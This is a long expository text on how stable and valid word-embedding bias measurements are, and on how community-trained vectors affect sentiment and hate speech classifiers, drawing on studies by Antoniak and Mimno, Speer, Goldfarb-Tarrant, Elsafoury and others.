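A word's nearest neighbours can change when researchers retrain a model on nearly the same text. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured this on six small corpora: two sections of the *New York Times*, the rulings of two American appeals courts, and the subreddits r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians. For each corpus and each of four algorithms, they trained 50 models on the documents in a fixed order, 50 on the documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample draws documents at random, with replacement,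 until it has as many as the original, so some documents appear more than once and about 37% are missing.

Changing the order of the documents made little difference beyond the variation between identical training runs, but bootstrap sampling made much more. In one bootstrap sample of the rulings of the court for the western United States, the words nearest to "abortion" concerned dates, viability and surgery. In another they concerned jails, visits and pain, and in a third, family members and parts of the body. Some pairs of top-ten lists had no words in common. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could have mistaken its list for evidence of how the court thinks about abortion.

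Cosine similarities between words varied more when Antoniak and Mimno cut a corpus to a fifth of its size. They recommend averaging the similarities over about 20 bootstrap samples.

Their r/AskHistorians corpus has about 4 million words, roughly a twentieth as many as the r/dating_advice corpus, so models trained on the larger subreddits should be more stable. But some comparisons use far less text, such as the left-leaning comments from 2013 in Yitzchak and colleagues' study.

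Excluding rare words does not solve the problem. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured a word's stability by how many of its ten nearest neighbours different models shared. In three word2vec models trained on the same newspaper arts articles, "metropolitan" and "national" were always neighbours of "international", but on average two models shared only four of the ten words.

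Wendlandt and colleagues then tried to predict the stability of 2,521 words across models trained on seven corpora with three algorithms. Their regression explained 30% of the variation, with or without word frequency as a predictor. Frequency alone explained less than 1%. Pairs of models were more stable when both corpora came from the same field, and GloVe was more stable than word2vec.

This is consistent with the results on frequency. In most pairs, the two models were trained on different corpora, and the differences between corpora may have outweighed the effect of frequency. Within a single corpus, rare words were less stable, but words of middling frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable. A minimum count of 100 therefore removes only some of the unreliable words.

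### The choice of word lists

Most association scores also depend on word lists that somebody chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 much-cited papers. Seven papers took lists from earlier research on bias in text, seven drew words from the corpus under study, and six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences. The papers often gave no reason for their choices.

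Some word lists contain the prejudice they are supposed to measure. One list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom". A list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "poverty". On a forum whose members object to unequal prison sentences, Black people's names could appear close to "jail" in the embedding, and the test would count this as dislike.

To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained models on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of words for women were to unpleasant words. One list has everyday words such as "woman", "girl" and "sister", another begins with "lady", "nun" and "heroine", and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". All six gave similar results in the romance model but varied widely in the history and biography model,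 so some lists would show a clear difference between the genres and others would show none. The lists also gave varying results on Google News, so a large corpus does not remove the problem.

Lists of surnames are also risky, because the most common surnames among Black and white Americans overlap. Both of the published lists that Antoniak and Mimno tested include "Harris" and "Robinson". They scored how far apart each pair of lists was from 0 to 1, and the surname lists scored 0.05, while lists for career and family scored 0.93. A test that uses the surname lists therefore has almost no difference between the groups to measure.

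A standard word list may also fit one side's vocabulary better than the other's. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, give the example of liberal media writing "immigrant" where conservative media write "alien". A list with only one of these words would miss much of what the other side writes about the same people.

WEAT's permutation test does not detect the effect of choosing different words for the lists, because it only rearranges the words already on them. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing several lists for the same concept and publishing all of them. If a result for a forum holds for only one of four reasonable lists, it reflects the choice of list.

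### What people discuss, and who is writing

Antoniak and Mimno used "marijuana" to show how easily a word's nearest neighbours can be mistaken for the writers' opinions. In the *New York Times* sports section, its nearest words included "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions". On r/AskScience they included "tobacco" and "caffeine", and in the rulings of an appeals court they included "heroin", "kilograms" and "distribute". Sports writers mention marijuana when a player fails a drug test, and appeals judges mention it when someone appeals against a drug conviction. The neighbours would be much the same whatever the writers thought of the drug, so they don't show that the judges regard it as a hard drug or that the sports writers regard it as a form of cheating.

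The same can happen to words for groups of people. Suppose members of a local forum share police reports that mention suspects' nationalities. The words for those nationalities will move towards "stabbing" and "arrested", even if the members only paste headlines or do so to complain about the coverage.

One way to test whether the forum's subject explains an association between a nationality and crime is to compare several nationalities in the same model. If "Swedish" lies as close to "arrested" as "Somali" does, the forum's subject explains the result. Another is to train a second model without the crime threads and see whether the association remains. If it does, members make the connection in other conversations too. Even a difference between nationalities could come from police or newspaper reports that mention some nationalities more often than others.

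People also post on their opponents' political forums. Enggaard and colleagues read comments by people who posted on both r/Democrats and r/Republican and found that some were arguing with the other side. These visitors use words as their own side does, which makes the two forums look more alike than their regular members are. If enough visitors insult a forum's party, they can also make the forum seem hostile to that party. Excluding people who post on both forums reduces the problem, but it also removes moderates who feel at home in both.

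Bots and moderators are another source of misleading text. Enggaard and colleagues removed about 69,000 repetitive comments from r/Republican and 28,000 from r/Democrats. They found many by searching for typical bot signatures, and others by looking for words that occur alongside unusually few different words for their frequency, which happens when someone posts the same message repeatedly. After this cleaning, the vector for "republican" in r/Republican still lay near "post", "sub" and "comment". Reading the comments showed that members were talking about the subreddit itself.

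### Checking scores against other evidence

If an association score measures what people believe, it should agree with other measures of those beliefs. Garg and colleagues found such agreement for occupations, where scores from the Google News vectors correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each job is. In tweets from American cities, three of the five associations were in the opposite direction from the one expected, even before van Loon and colleagues controlled for name frequency. Areas where white respondents expressed more racial resentment had lower anti-Black WEAT scores.

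Few forums have survey data on their members, so researchers sometimes check scores against what they would expect to find. Spliethöver and colleagues collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news outlets and trained separate models on the liberal, neutral and conservative ones. From research in psychology, they expected the conservative models to show more bias against women, African-Americans and Muslims. They compared word2vec with three alternatives that should cope better with small corpora:

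- FRAGE, which trains the model to hide whether a word is rare or common
- BERT with further training on the news articles
- BERT vectors averaged over all of a word's uses in the articles

The table shows each method's correlation with human ratings of word similarity, followed by the conservative model's WEAT score minus the liberal model's. A positive difference is in the expected direction.

| Method | Word similarity | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap | Religion gap |
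|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.02 to 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| FRAGE | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BERT, further training | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.18 | −0.43 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

No method matched the expected results well on all three tests. The choice of method often affected the scores more than the choice of outlets did. For religion, the conservative articles scored −0.30 with word2vec and 1.18 with FRAGE. A score can also match expectations by accident. Word2vec came close to the best result on gender, although its vectors had almost no relation to what words mean.

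The averaged BERT vectors were the best at word similarity, but they barely distinguished liberal from conservative outlets. BERT learned mostly from other text, which may hide what is particular to the articles. Enggaard and colleagues had a similar problem with a contextual model, which almost never detected the change when they swapped two words completely. Good general-purpose vectors are therefore not necessarily good at showing how communities differ.

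Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that word2vec failed because the corpus was too small. This seems doubtful, because Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, trained word2vec on fewer articles and scored much higher on the same similarity test. Their models trained on the left-wing HuffPost (101,000 articles) and the right-wing Breitbart (81,000) scored 0.65 and 0.57. The settings or text preparation may explain the failure better than corpus size. A quick word similarity test would reveal vectors this poor before anyone interpreted their associations.

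Spinde and colleagues tested whether the distance between two outlets' vectors for a word could identify biased words, meaning those that convey a strong opinion. They mapped the HuffPost model onto the Breitbart model and compared the vectors of words that student volunteers had judged to be biased. The median cosine similarity between the outlets was 0.60 for these words and 0.56 for the whole vocabulary, so the biased words differed slightly less than words in general. For a longer list of biased words from an earlier study, the median was 0.52.

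They also examined the 1,000 words with the largest distances, of which 387 were names and 59 were abbreviations or noise. They judged that 172 of the remaining 554 (31%) could convey bias, although their conclusion gives the figure as about 25%.

This may not be a failure of the vectors. Distance measures how differently two outlets use a word, not how loaded the word is. An insult can be just as insulting in both outlets and differ only in its target.

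### Testing a difference between two forums

These checks can be combined to test whether two forums really use a word such as "liberal" differently.

1. **Resample.** Draw about 20 bootstrap samples from each forum, train and align the models, and see how much the distance for "liberal" varies. Sampling members instead of posts also shows whether a few prolific people cause the difference.
2. **Match frequencies.** Use the same amount of text from both forums. If one uses the word 3,000 times and the other 300 times, remove random posts that contain it from the first until the counts are similar.
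3. **Shuffle the labels.** Pool the two forums' members, assign them at random to two new groups of the original sizes, and train, align and measure again. Repeat this many times to see what distances arise when there is no real difference between the groups.
4. **Read the posts.** Look at a random sample of posts that contain the word.

Here are invented results for three words after 99 shuffles, which require 198 extra models.

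| Word | Uses per forum | Real distance | Average shuffled distance | Shuffles with at least the real distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liberal | 9,000 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 of 99 |
| filibuster | 60 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 29 of 99 |
| tuesday | 8,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 34 of 99 |

The distance between the forums is largest for "filibuster", but randomly shuffled groups of members produce a distance that large almost a third of the time, because each vector comes from only 60 uses. The p-value is (29 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.30, where the added ones count the real grouping as one of the possible groupings. For "tuesday" it is 0.35. No shuffle reached the real distance for "liberal", so its p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 shuffles can give. Its distance is also four times the average across the shuffles.

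Matching a word's counts has to come before shuffling. If a word had 3,000 uses on one forum and 300 on the other, shuffling without matching would put about 1,650 uses in each group. Both shuffled vectors would be more precise than the real vector from the smaller forum, so the real distance would look too large even if both forums used the word the same way. Removing posts to match counts is impractical for a whole vocabulary. Spinde and colleagues instead compared each word's distance with those of other words of similar frequency.

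Shuffling members instead of posts keeps each person's posts together. If one member wrote "liberal arts" 500 times, shuffling posts would spread those uses over both groups and make the shuffled distances too small.

Testing many words also produces false positives. With a vocabulary of 5,738 words, as in the comparison of r/Democrats and r/Republican, about 57 would reach a p-value of 0.01 by chance. A researcher should either choose a few words in advance or check that far more than 57 reach that threshold.

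The test may also miss some real differences. If one forum uses "settlement" only for legal agreements and the other only for inhabited places, every shuffled group contains both senses. According to *A Wind of Change* (2019), models may show more change for words with such mixed uses. That would raise the shuffled distances and make the real distance look less unusual.

Even when a word passes the shuffling test, someone should read the posts, because shuffling does not remove differences in subject or in who is writing. If one forum discusses college courses and the other elections, "liberal" will pass easily, although nobody disagrees about what it means. Ideally, the reader should not know which forum each post came from, and should record whether the writer makes the association, quotes it or argues against it.

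## Sentiment classifiers that take on a corpus's associations

A sentiment classifier rates text as positive or negative. Companies use these classifiers to track what customers and social media users write about them. A classifier that works from word vectors also rates words that should have no rating, such as people's names. A name might lie close to negative words because of prejudice, because of the subjects a corpus covers, or just because the name is rare. The reason matters a lot to someone studying a forum's members, but a person whose name lowers a score is affected the same way in each case.

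### How a name gets a score

The simplest classifier of this kind starts with a list of words that people have labelled as positive or negative. Logistic regression then looks for a vector *w* and a number *b* that make

score(*v*) = *w* · *v* + *b*

high for the vectors of positive words and low for those of negative words. The function σ turns the score into a probability. One can picture *w* as a direction in the embedding space, and words that lie further along it score higher.

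In this invented example, the training list has only two words, and training has arrived at *w* = (5, 0) and *b* = 0.

| Word | Vector | Label in the training list | Score | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | (0.8, 0.6) | positive | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| nasty | (−0.8, 0.6) | negative | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| Fatma | (−0.28, 0.96) | none | −1.4 | 0.20 |

The formula gives "Fatma" a negative score, although nobody labelled the name as negative, because it scores any vector and the vector for "Fatma" leans towards "nasty". The two words occur in similar contexts, perhaps in crime reports.

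The score is closely related to the association scores used to study forums. Here *w* is 3.125 times the difference between the vectors for "pleasant" and "nasty", so the score for "Fatma" is 3.125 times the difference between its cosines with those two words (0.352 − 0.8). With thousands of training words, logistic regression gives some words more influence than others, and the direction it finds may not match the direction between any two word lists a researcher would write down.

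### Speer's demonstration

In ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017), Robyn Speer, who worked on the Numberbatch vectors, built a classifier like this from standard parts. It used GloVe vectors for 1.9 million words, trained on Common Crawl. Hu and Liu's widely used 2004 list of positive and negative words supplied the labels. Speer trained a logistic classifier on 90% of the labelled words, and it classified 95% of the rest correctly. To score a sentence, the program averaged the scores of its words. A score of 0 means that positive and negative are equally likely.

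| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

For comparison, "this example is okay" scored 2.80 and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18.

Averaging the word scores understates the gap between the names. The last four sentences differ in one word out of four, so the gap of 2.7 between the Emily and Shaniqua sentences means the names themselves are about 10.8 apart. That is roughly the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0) in the same classifier. In a 100-word text that mentions the name once, the gap would shrink to about 0.1, but such errors don't cancel out over many texts because they always go in the same direction. When Speer used word vectors to analyse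 restaurant reviews, Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

The classifier initially had no neutral category for names. Speer tried adding 800 neutral words and weighting the program strongly towards neutral predictions, but the results were not much different.

Speer then scored 160 first names: 50 typical of white Americans, 50 of Black Americans, 30 of Hispanic people and 30 of Muslims. Seven had no vector. Speer summarised the result with an F-value, the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them, which would be about 1 if a name's group made no difference. Speer repeated the test with two other sets of vectors.

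| Vectors | Accuracy on held-out sentiment words | F-value for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Because the Google News vectors are case-sensitive, Speer converted the entries to lowercase and kept the most common spelling of each. The vectors trained on edited news still did no better than those trained on the open web, though it is not clear that they did worse, because the two F-values are close and each comes from a single classifier. Sweeney and Najafian trained the same kind of classifier on the same list of words and got the opposite order when they scored religions, with an RNSB of 0.37 for GloVe, 0.10 for Google News and 0.03 for ConceptNet's vectors.

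Both tests found the least bias in ConceptNet's Numberbatch vectors, though the groups' scores still differed significantly in Speer's test (p = 0.012). Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, since Numberbatch was better at both. The comparison can't show whether Numberbatch did better because its makers corrected for prejudice, because it uses curated sources, or both.

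Some of the gap between names may also come from word frequency. Van Loon and colleagues found that rare names tend to lie near negative words, and many of the Black names on Speer's list, such as "Lashandra" and "Tashika", are uncommon. If so, the scores are weaker evidence of racism on the web than they seem, but the classifier is just as unfair to people with these names.

### German and foreign names

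In *Bias in word embeddings*, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues trained a classifier on their German word vectors to predict whether a word is positive or negative. They then gave it first names typical of nine groups: German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, American, Russian and Arabic. They also compared men's names with women's. Names have no sentiment, so an unbiased classifier should score all of them at zero.

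The classifier gave positive scores to Germans and negative ones to foreigners. The vectors associated men and women with different sentiment, and this difference carried over to the classifier unchanged.

The vectors trained on political parties' social media content contained more prejudice than the Wikipedia ones, so one would expect them to give the wider gap between German and foreign names. But Wikipedia is not a safe choice either. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020) quotes Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, who stress that even text from a "formal and controlled environment like Wikipedia" produced biased vectors.

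### Correcting the vectors or the classifier

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two remedies that both use a sentiment vector, which runs from negative words to positive ones, such as from "bad" to "good".

- **Correcting the vectors.** Take a list of words that ought to be neutral and remove the part of each word's vector that lies along the sentiment vector.
- **Correcting the classifier.** Leave the word vectors alone, and turn the boundary that the classifier has learned between positive and negative until it is at right angles to the sentiment vector. Only a word's position along the sentiment vector then affects its score.

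Both reduced the bias, but correcting the classifier worked much better. The three invented vectors show how this can happen. Suppose the researchers' sentiment vector is (0.96, 0.28), which is close but not identical to the direction (1, 0) that the classifier learned. The dot product of "Fatma" with the sentiment vector is −0.28 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.28 = 0, so the name is already neutral by the researchers' definition. Correcting its vector changes nothing, and the classifier still scores it at −1.4.

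Turning the classifier instead changes *w* from (5, 0) to (4.8, 1.4).

| Word | Original score | After correcting the vectors | After correcting the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| nasty | −4.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Fatma | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

The example is extreme, but real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the two directions can differ a lot. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues attribute their result to further associations that the classifier learns from its training words, which a correction along one line does not remove. Correcting the classifier also covers every word at once, including names left off the neutral list. This correction would not help with a name that lies towards the negative end of the sentiment vector itself.

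Gonen and Goldberg had found the same weakness in corrections for gender. *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) reports that after researchers remove the gender direction from an embedding, words with the same gender stereotype, such as "receptionist" and "hairdresser", still group together. A program that screens job applications could learn from one such word to treat the others the same way.

Correcting the vectors does not always make a classifier less biased. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) tested classifiers that predict people's occupations and found that standard corrections can make them more biased. The corrected vectors gave the classifiers a less noisy signal of gender, presumably because gender was now concentrated in openly gendered words such as "she". However, *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) corrected vectors for several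 groups at once and found that a sentiment classifier's predictions then varied substantially less.

Speer suggests other remedies that leave the vectors unchanged. A second program could determine whether a word should have a sentiment at all, or a person could set the scores for names to zero. The oldest method is to count only the words on the labelled list, which excludes names but also any positive or negative word that the list leaves out.

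### Whether a bias score predicts a biased application

Many researchers who correct vectors check their work with WEAT, assuming that a lower score will make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no earlier research confirming this. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they tested it on hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word like "she" refers to.

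They trained word2vec and fastText vectors on Wikipedia for the first task and on tweets for the second. They then made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors of listed words afterwards. For each version, they measured the WEAT effect size and trained the application on the vectors. They measured the application's bias as the difference between its error rates for two groups. If the WEAT effect size is a useful bias score, it should rise and fall with this difference over hundreds of models.

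Bias in the embeddings, as measured by the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), mostly did not predict bias in the programs that used them. In coreference resolution, the two were moderately correlated with word2vec and uncorrelated with fastText. In detecting English hate speech against women and men, they had no overall relationship. WEAT and the gap in recall (the share of hate speech that the program catches) rose together when the vectors were moved, but changed in opposite directions when the training text was edited. Detection of Spanish hate speech against women and migrants showed no reliable positive relationship either.

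The training method reversed the English detector's gender gap. With unmodified fastText vectors, its precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT is still a good way for social scientists and others to describe human texts, but that engineers should not use it to judge whether a system is fair. Community models can therefore still serve their main use, which is describing a community's texts.

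Their result also doesn't contradict the experiments with names. Speer, like Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, trained classifiers on the sentiment of single words and then scored single words, so the direction each classifier learned was close to what an association test measures. A hate speech detector learns from whole tweets labelled by people, and the direction that separates hateful tweets from harmless ones may have little to do with the line between career and family words. The finding that a sentiment classifier picks up associations from its vectors therefore still holds, but their result does contradict the broader claim that a lower bias score generally makes applications fairer.

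### Matching the word lists to the task

Katô and Miyao suspected that some of the missing correlation came from the word lists. One of the WEAT tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used compares maths and arts, while the coreference test is about occupations. The coreference test checks whether a program handles a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" equally well when "he" becomes "she". In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the word lists from each application's own test data. They also added RNSB and a comparison of tweets in African-American and white English. The table shows the range of rank correlations between each bias score and the application's bias.

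| Application | WEAT, standard lists | WEAT, matched lists | RNSB, matched lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

With matched lists, WEAT predicted bias in coreference resolution very well, but bias in hate speech detection remained almost unpredictable, even from RNSB, which is itself based on a classifier. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, whereas the coreference test depends directly on whether an occupation lies closer to "he" or "she". Even in coreference resolution, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 produced a gap of about 0.1 in the program's F1 score.

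The high correlations may also overstate how well WEAT predicts bias in applications. To create embeddings with different amounts of bias, Katô and Miyao moved or rebalanced an expanded version of the same lists they used for the matched test, so they were changing the occupation words that both the score and the application depended on. Vectors trained on two different forums differ in many uncontrolled ways, and a WEAT score might predict much less about classifiers built on them.

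More recent work on hate speech also found little connection. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) corrected three sets of published vectors for bias in two ways and retrained a detector on each version. Their measures of bias disagreed even before they trained a detector. The fastText vectors had the strongest stereotypes but the smallest difference in sentiment between women and men, while the reverse was true for GloVe.

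The mismatch between bias scores and detector errors was clearest with the Google News vectors. The stronger correction, which completely removes the gender direction from neutral words, slightly improved all three measures of gender bias, but it also made the detector significantly more likely to miss hate speech aimed at women (p = 0.041). Most of the other changes in missed hate speech were not significant, and with so many comparisons one or two significant results could be chance. The result is therefore better evidence that the bias scores are unreliable than that the correction does harm.

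### Testing the classifier itself

The alternative is to test the finished program on sentences that differ only in the person they mention. In 2018 Kiritchenko and Mohammad did this for 219 systems that research teams entered in a contest to predict sentiment and emotion. They created 8,640 sentences by filling in templates such as "<Person> feels <emotional state word>" with names and words associated with different races and genders. *Sentiment and Bias* quotes their conclusion that more than 75% of the systems tended to give higher scores to one gender or race. The differences were small, averaging less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

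The contest systems therefore show a much milder version of the problem than Speer's scores do. Speer deliberately took the easiest option at every step and trained the classifier only on single words. Small differences can still matter when a company ranks thousands of people or restaurants by their average score.

The same kind of test works for contextual models. For example, Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, define bias as a difference in the sentiment that a classifier assigns. A researcher could similarly test a sentiment classifier built on a forum's vectors by swapping the names in real posts and comparing the scores with those from a classifier built on general vectors.

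## Hate speech and political classifiers trained on community text

A forum's prejudices only make a sentiment classifier worse, but they may help a hate speech detector. The detector has to recognise abuse, and abusive forums contain plenty of it, often in words that newspapers and encyclopedias rarely print. However, word vectors trained on these forums also reflect how members talk about the people they abuse, so the detector may mistake a harmless mention of those people for an attack.

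Both effects come from how close words are in the embedding. Suppose engineers train a hate speech detector on labelled posts in which one homophobic slur is common and another never appears. The detector flags any word whose cosine similarity to the first slur is above 0.5, a threshold invented for this example.

| Word | Similarity to the known slur, general model | Similarity to the known slur, forum model |
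|---|---|---|
| second slur | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| queer | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| tuesday | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the forum's vectors, the detector catches the second slur but also flags "queer", which many gay people call themselves. With the general vectors, it flags neither word. Real models show the same contrast, with homophobic slurs among the nearest neighbours of "queer" only in the models trained on social media or slang. But real detectors read whole posts and can learn from harmless examples that "queer" is often not an insult, so experiments are needed to show how much of either effect remains.

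### Five sets of vectors on five datasets

Elsafoury and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022 with the five published models whose bias they measured. They first tested whether each model places similar kinds of insult together, using 5,963 offensive expressions from Hurtlex, a lexicon that sorts them into categories such as ethnic slurs, words about disability and words about crime. They hid the category of 30% of the expressions and predicted it from the categories of the nearest neighbours among the rest.

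The Urban Dictionary vectors did best on seven of the 11 categories, and on an eighth by a small margin. The Google News vectors did best on words about crime, which newspapers often report. The 4chan and 8chan model scored significantly lower overall than both, possibly because members of /pol/ use insults interchangeably. In that model, the words nearest to a popular insult for weak men include both "loser" and homophobic slurs, so a word's neighbours don't reliably indicate its category.

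The main test by Elsafoury and colleagues was how well each model's vectors helped detect abusive posts. They fed the vectors into a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a post's words in order from both ends, and trained it on posts that people had labelled as abusive or not. They froze the vectors, so training adjusted only the network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

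| Dataset | Posts | Google News | Wikipedia | Twitter | Urban Dictionary | 4chan and 8chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval (tweets about immigrants and women) | 12,722 | 0.604 | 0.586 | 0.620 | 0.560 | 0.602 |
| Kaggle (insults in online comments) | 7,425 | 0.614 | 0.660 | 0.587 | 0.725 | 0.727 |
| Twitter sexism | 14,742 | 0.688 | 0.699 | 0.667 | 0.678 | 0.574 |
| Twitter racism | 13,349 | 0.591 | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.663 | 0.631 |
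| Jigsaw (Wikipedia discussion pages) | 99,738 | 0.461 | 0.458 | 0.519 | 0.467 | 0.474 |

A model trained on social media or slang performed best on four of the five datasets, and the lead was significant on all of those except HatEval. The 4chan and 8chan vectors ranked first on the Kaggle insults dataset but last, by a wide margin, on the Twitter sexism dataset.

The first-place ranking is less secure than the last-place one. Each score is an unweighted average over 13 groups of posts: one for each Hurtlex category, one for posts with words from several categories, and one for posts with none. Some groups are so small that their scores swing between 0 and 1. On Kaggle, the 4chan model scored a perfect 1 on posts with words for female genitalia, where Urban Dictionary scored 0.666. If the 4chan model had also scored 0.666 there, its average would have been 0.701, behind Urban Dictionary's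 0.725.

Results for the two largest groups are more reliable. Posts with no Hurtlex words make up 40% to 66% of each dataset, and posts with words from several categories make up 5% to 25%. In both groups, a social media model, usually the Twitter one, is again best on the same four datasets, so the general finding holds. But the 4chan model is never best in either group. On Twitter sexism it is worst in both, scoring 0.561 and 0.586, while the other models score at least 0.629 and 0.695.

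Sexist writing often contains no swear words. Elsafoury and colleagues give the example of writing that women belong in the kitchen. This could explain why a vocabulary of insults gave no advantage on the sexist tweets, but not why the 4chan vectors did so much worse than the others.

### Whether the associations do harm

Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, defines systematic offensive stereotyping as an association in word embeddings between profanity and marginalised groups. Elsafoury measures it using the cosine similarity between swear words and inoffensive words for groups of people, which can show whether a model places "lesbian" closer to profanity than "heterosexual".

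All 15 static models that Elsafoury tested had this bias, and it was significantly stronger towards marginalised groups. Three contextual models had it too, but their scores were not always higher for marginalised groups. The comparison suggests that vectors trained on general text have this problem as well as those trained on forums, because people swear about minorities in many kinds of text.

Elsafoury also checked the scores against surveys of online hate in Germany, Finland, the United States and Britain. According to the slides *Comparative Study on Word Embeddings and Social NLP Tasks*, most of the hateful content in those surveys targets LGBTQ people, followed by non-white ethnic groups and then women.

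Elsafoury found no evidence that detectors built on the more biased vectors were less accurate or less fair, whether the bias was racial, gendered or of the offensive kind. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had likewise found that WEAT scores did not predict errors in hate speech detection. Biased vectors could still affect detectors, because bias scores disagree so often that a real effect could go unnoticed. Someone choosing vectors should therefore compare the detector's errors for each group directly.

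### Vectors trained on hostile pages

In *Source-driven Representations for Hate Speech Detection*, Merenda, Zaghi and colleagues (2018) made word vectors specifically for detecting hate speech in Italian, whereas the 4chan and Urban Dictionary models were not made for a particular detector. They called the vectors polarised embeddings because they chose the corpus for its slant. They collected 1.18 million comments, or about 13 million words, from public Facebook pages that might promote or attract hate speech. Some pages were hostile to migrants, and others supported women's or LGBT rights. Three pages, including the politician Matteo Salvini's, supplied 79% of the comments.

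They compared the resulting skip-gram vectors with GloVe vectors trained on the Italian Wikipedia, a corpus about 25 times larger. The three words nearest to "immigrati" (immigrants) in the Wikipedia model were other words for migrants, while the Facebook model's list included "clandestini", a hostile term for illegal immigrants. For "trans", the nearest words in the Wikipedia model were "europ", "express" and "airlines", presumably from company names. In the Facebook model they were "gay", along with a slur for lesbians and a vulgar word for prostitutes, which reflect both the subject and contempt for it.

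Merenda and colleagues tested the vectors on 6,000 Facebook comments and tweets, 39% of them hateful. They trained on 80% and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They used a convolutional neural network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between the two classes. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

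| Input | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia vectors | 0.760 | 0.728 |
| Facebook vectors | 0.786 | 0.750 |
| Counts of words, phrases and character sequences | – | 0.802 |
| Counts plus Wikipedia vectors | – | 0.806 |
| Counts plus Facebook vectors | – | 0.807 |

The Facebook vectors did better than the other set when the classifier used only vectors, but simple counts beat both sets. Adding either set of vectors to the counts improved the classifier almost not at all.

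The advantage of the Facebook vectors may also have little to do with hate. Half of the test data came from Facebook, and the Facebook model had vectors for 55% of the words in the training data, compared with 45% for the Wikipedia model. Comments on football pages contain the same slang and misspellings, so vectors trained on such comments might have done just as well. The two models also used different training algorithms.

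A second experiment tested whether a comment's source could replace human labels. Merenda and colleagues labelled comments from the hostile pages as hateful and those on an Italian news agency's page as harmless, then trained a classifier on 100,000 of them. Its macro F1 score was only 0.464, compared with 0.807 for a classifier trained on a few thousand human-labelled comments and 0.383 for always guessing the more common class. The page a comment appears on is therefore a weak predictor of whether it is hateful, even when the page was chosen for its hostility.

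In *Twitter-based Polarised Embeddings for Abusive Language Detection*, Graumans, David and Caselli (2019) applied a similar idea to Twitter, using tweets about controversial topics instead of tweets from chosen communities.

The German experiment in *Bias in word embeddings* (2020) goes furthest in matching word vectors to the text being classified. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments from the Facebook pages of German parties and trained neural networks to distinguish them. They started the networks with four kinds of vectors: random ones, and ones trained on Wikipedia, on the parties' social media content, or on sexist comments. The detectors worked better the closer the bias in their vectors was to the bias in the comments, and the best one, which used the vectors trained on sexist comments, reached 92% accuracy.

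That figure depends on favourable conditions. The network could adjust the vectors during training, and the test used only comments whose words had vectors. Half the comments were sexist, a far higher share than on a real page. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 comments are sexist and that the detector correctly classifies 92% of both sexist and non-sexist comments. It would flag 184 of the 200 sexist comments and 784 of the 9,800 others, so about four in five flagged comments would not be sexist.

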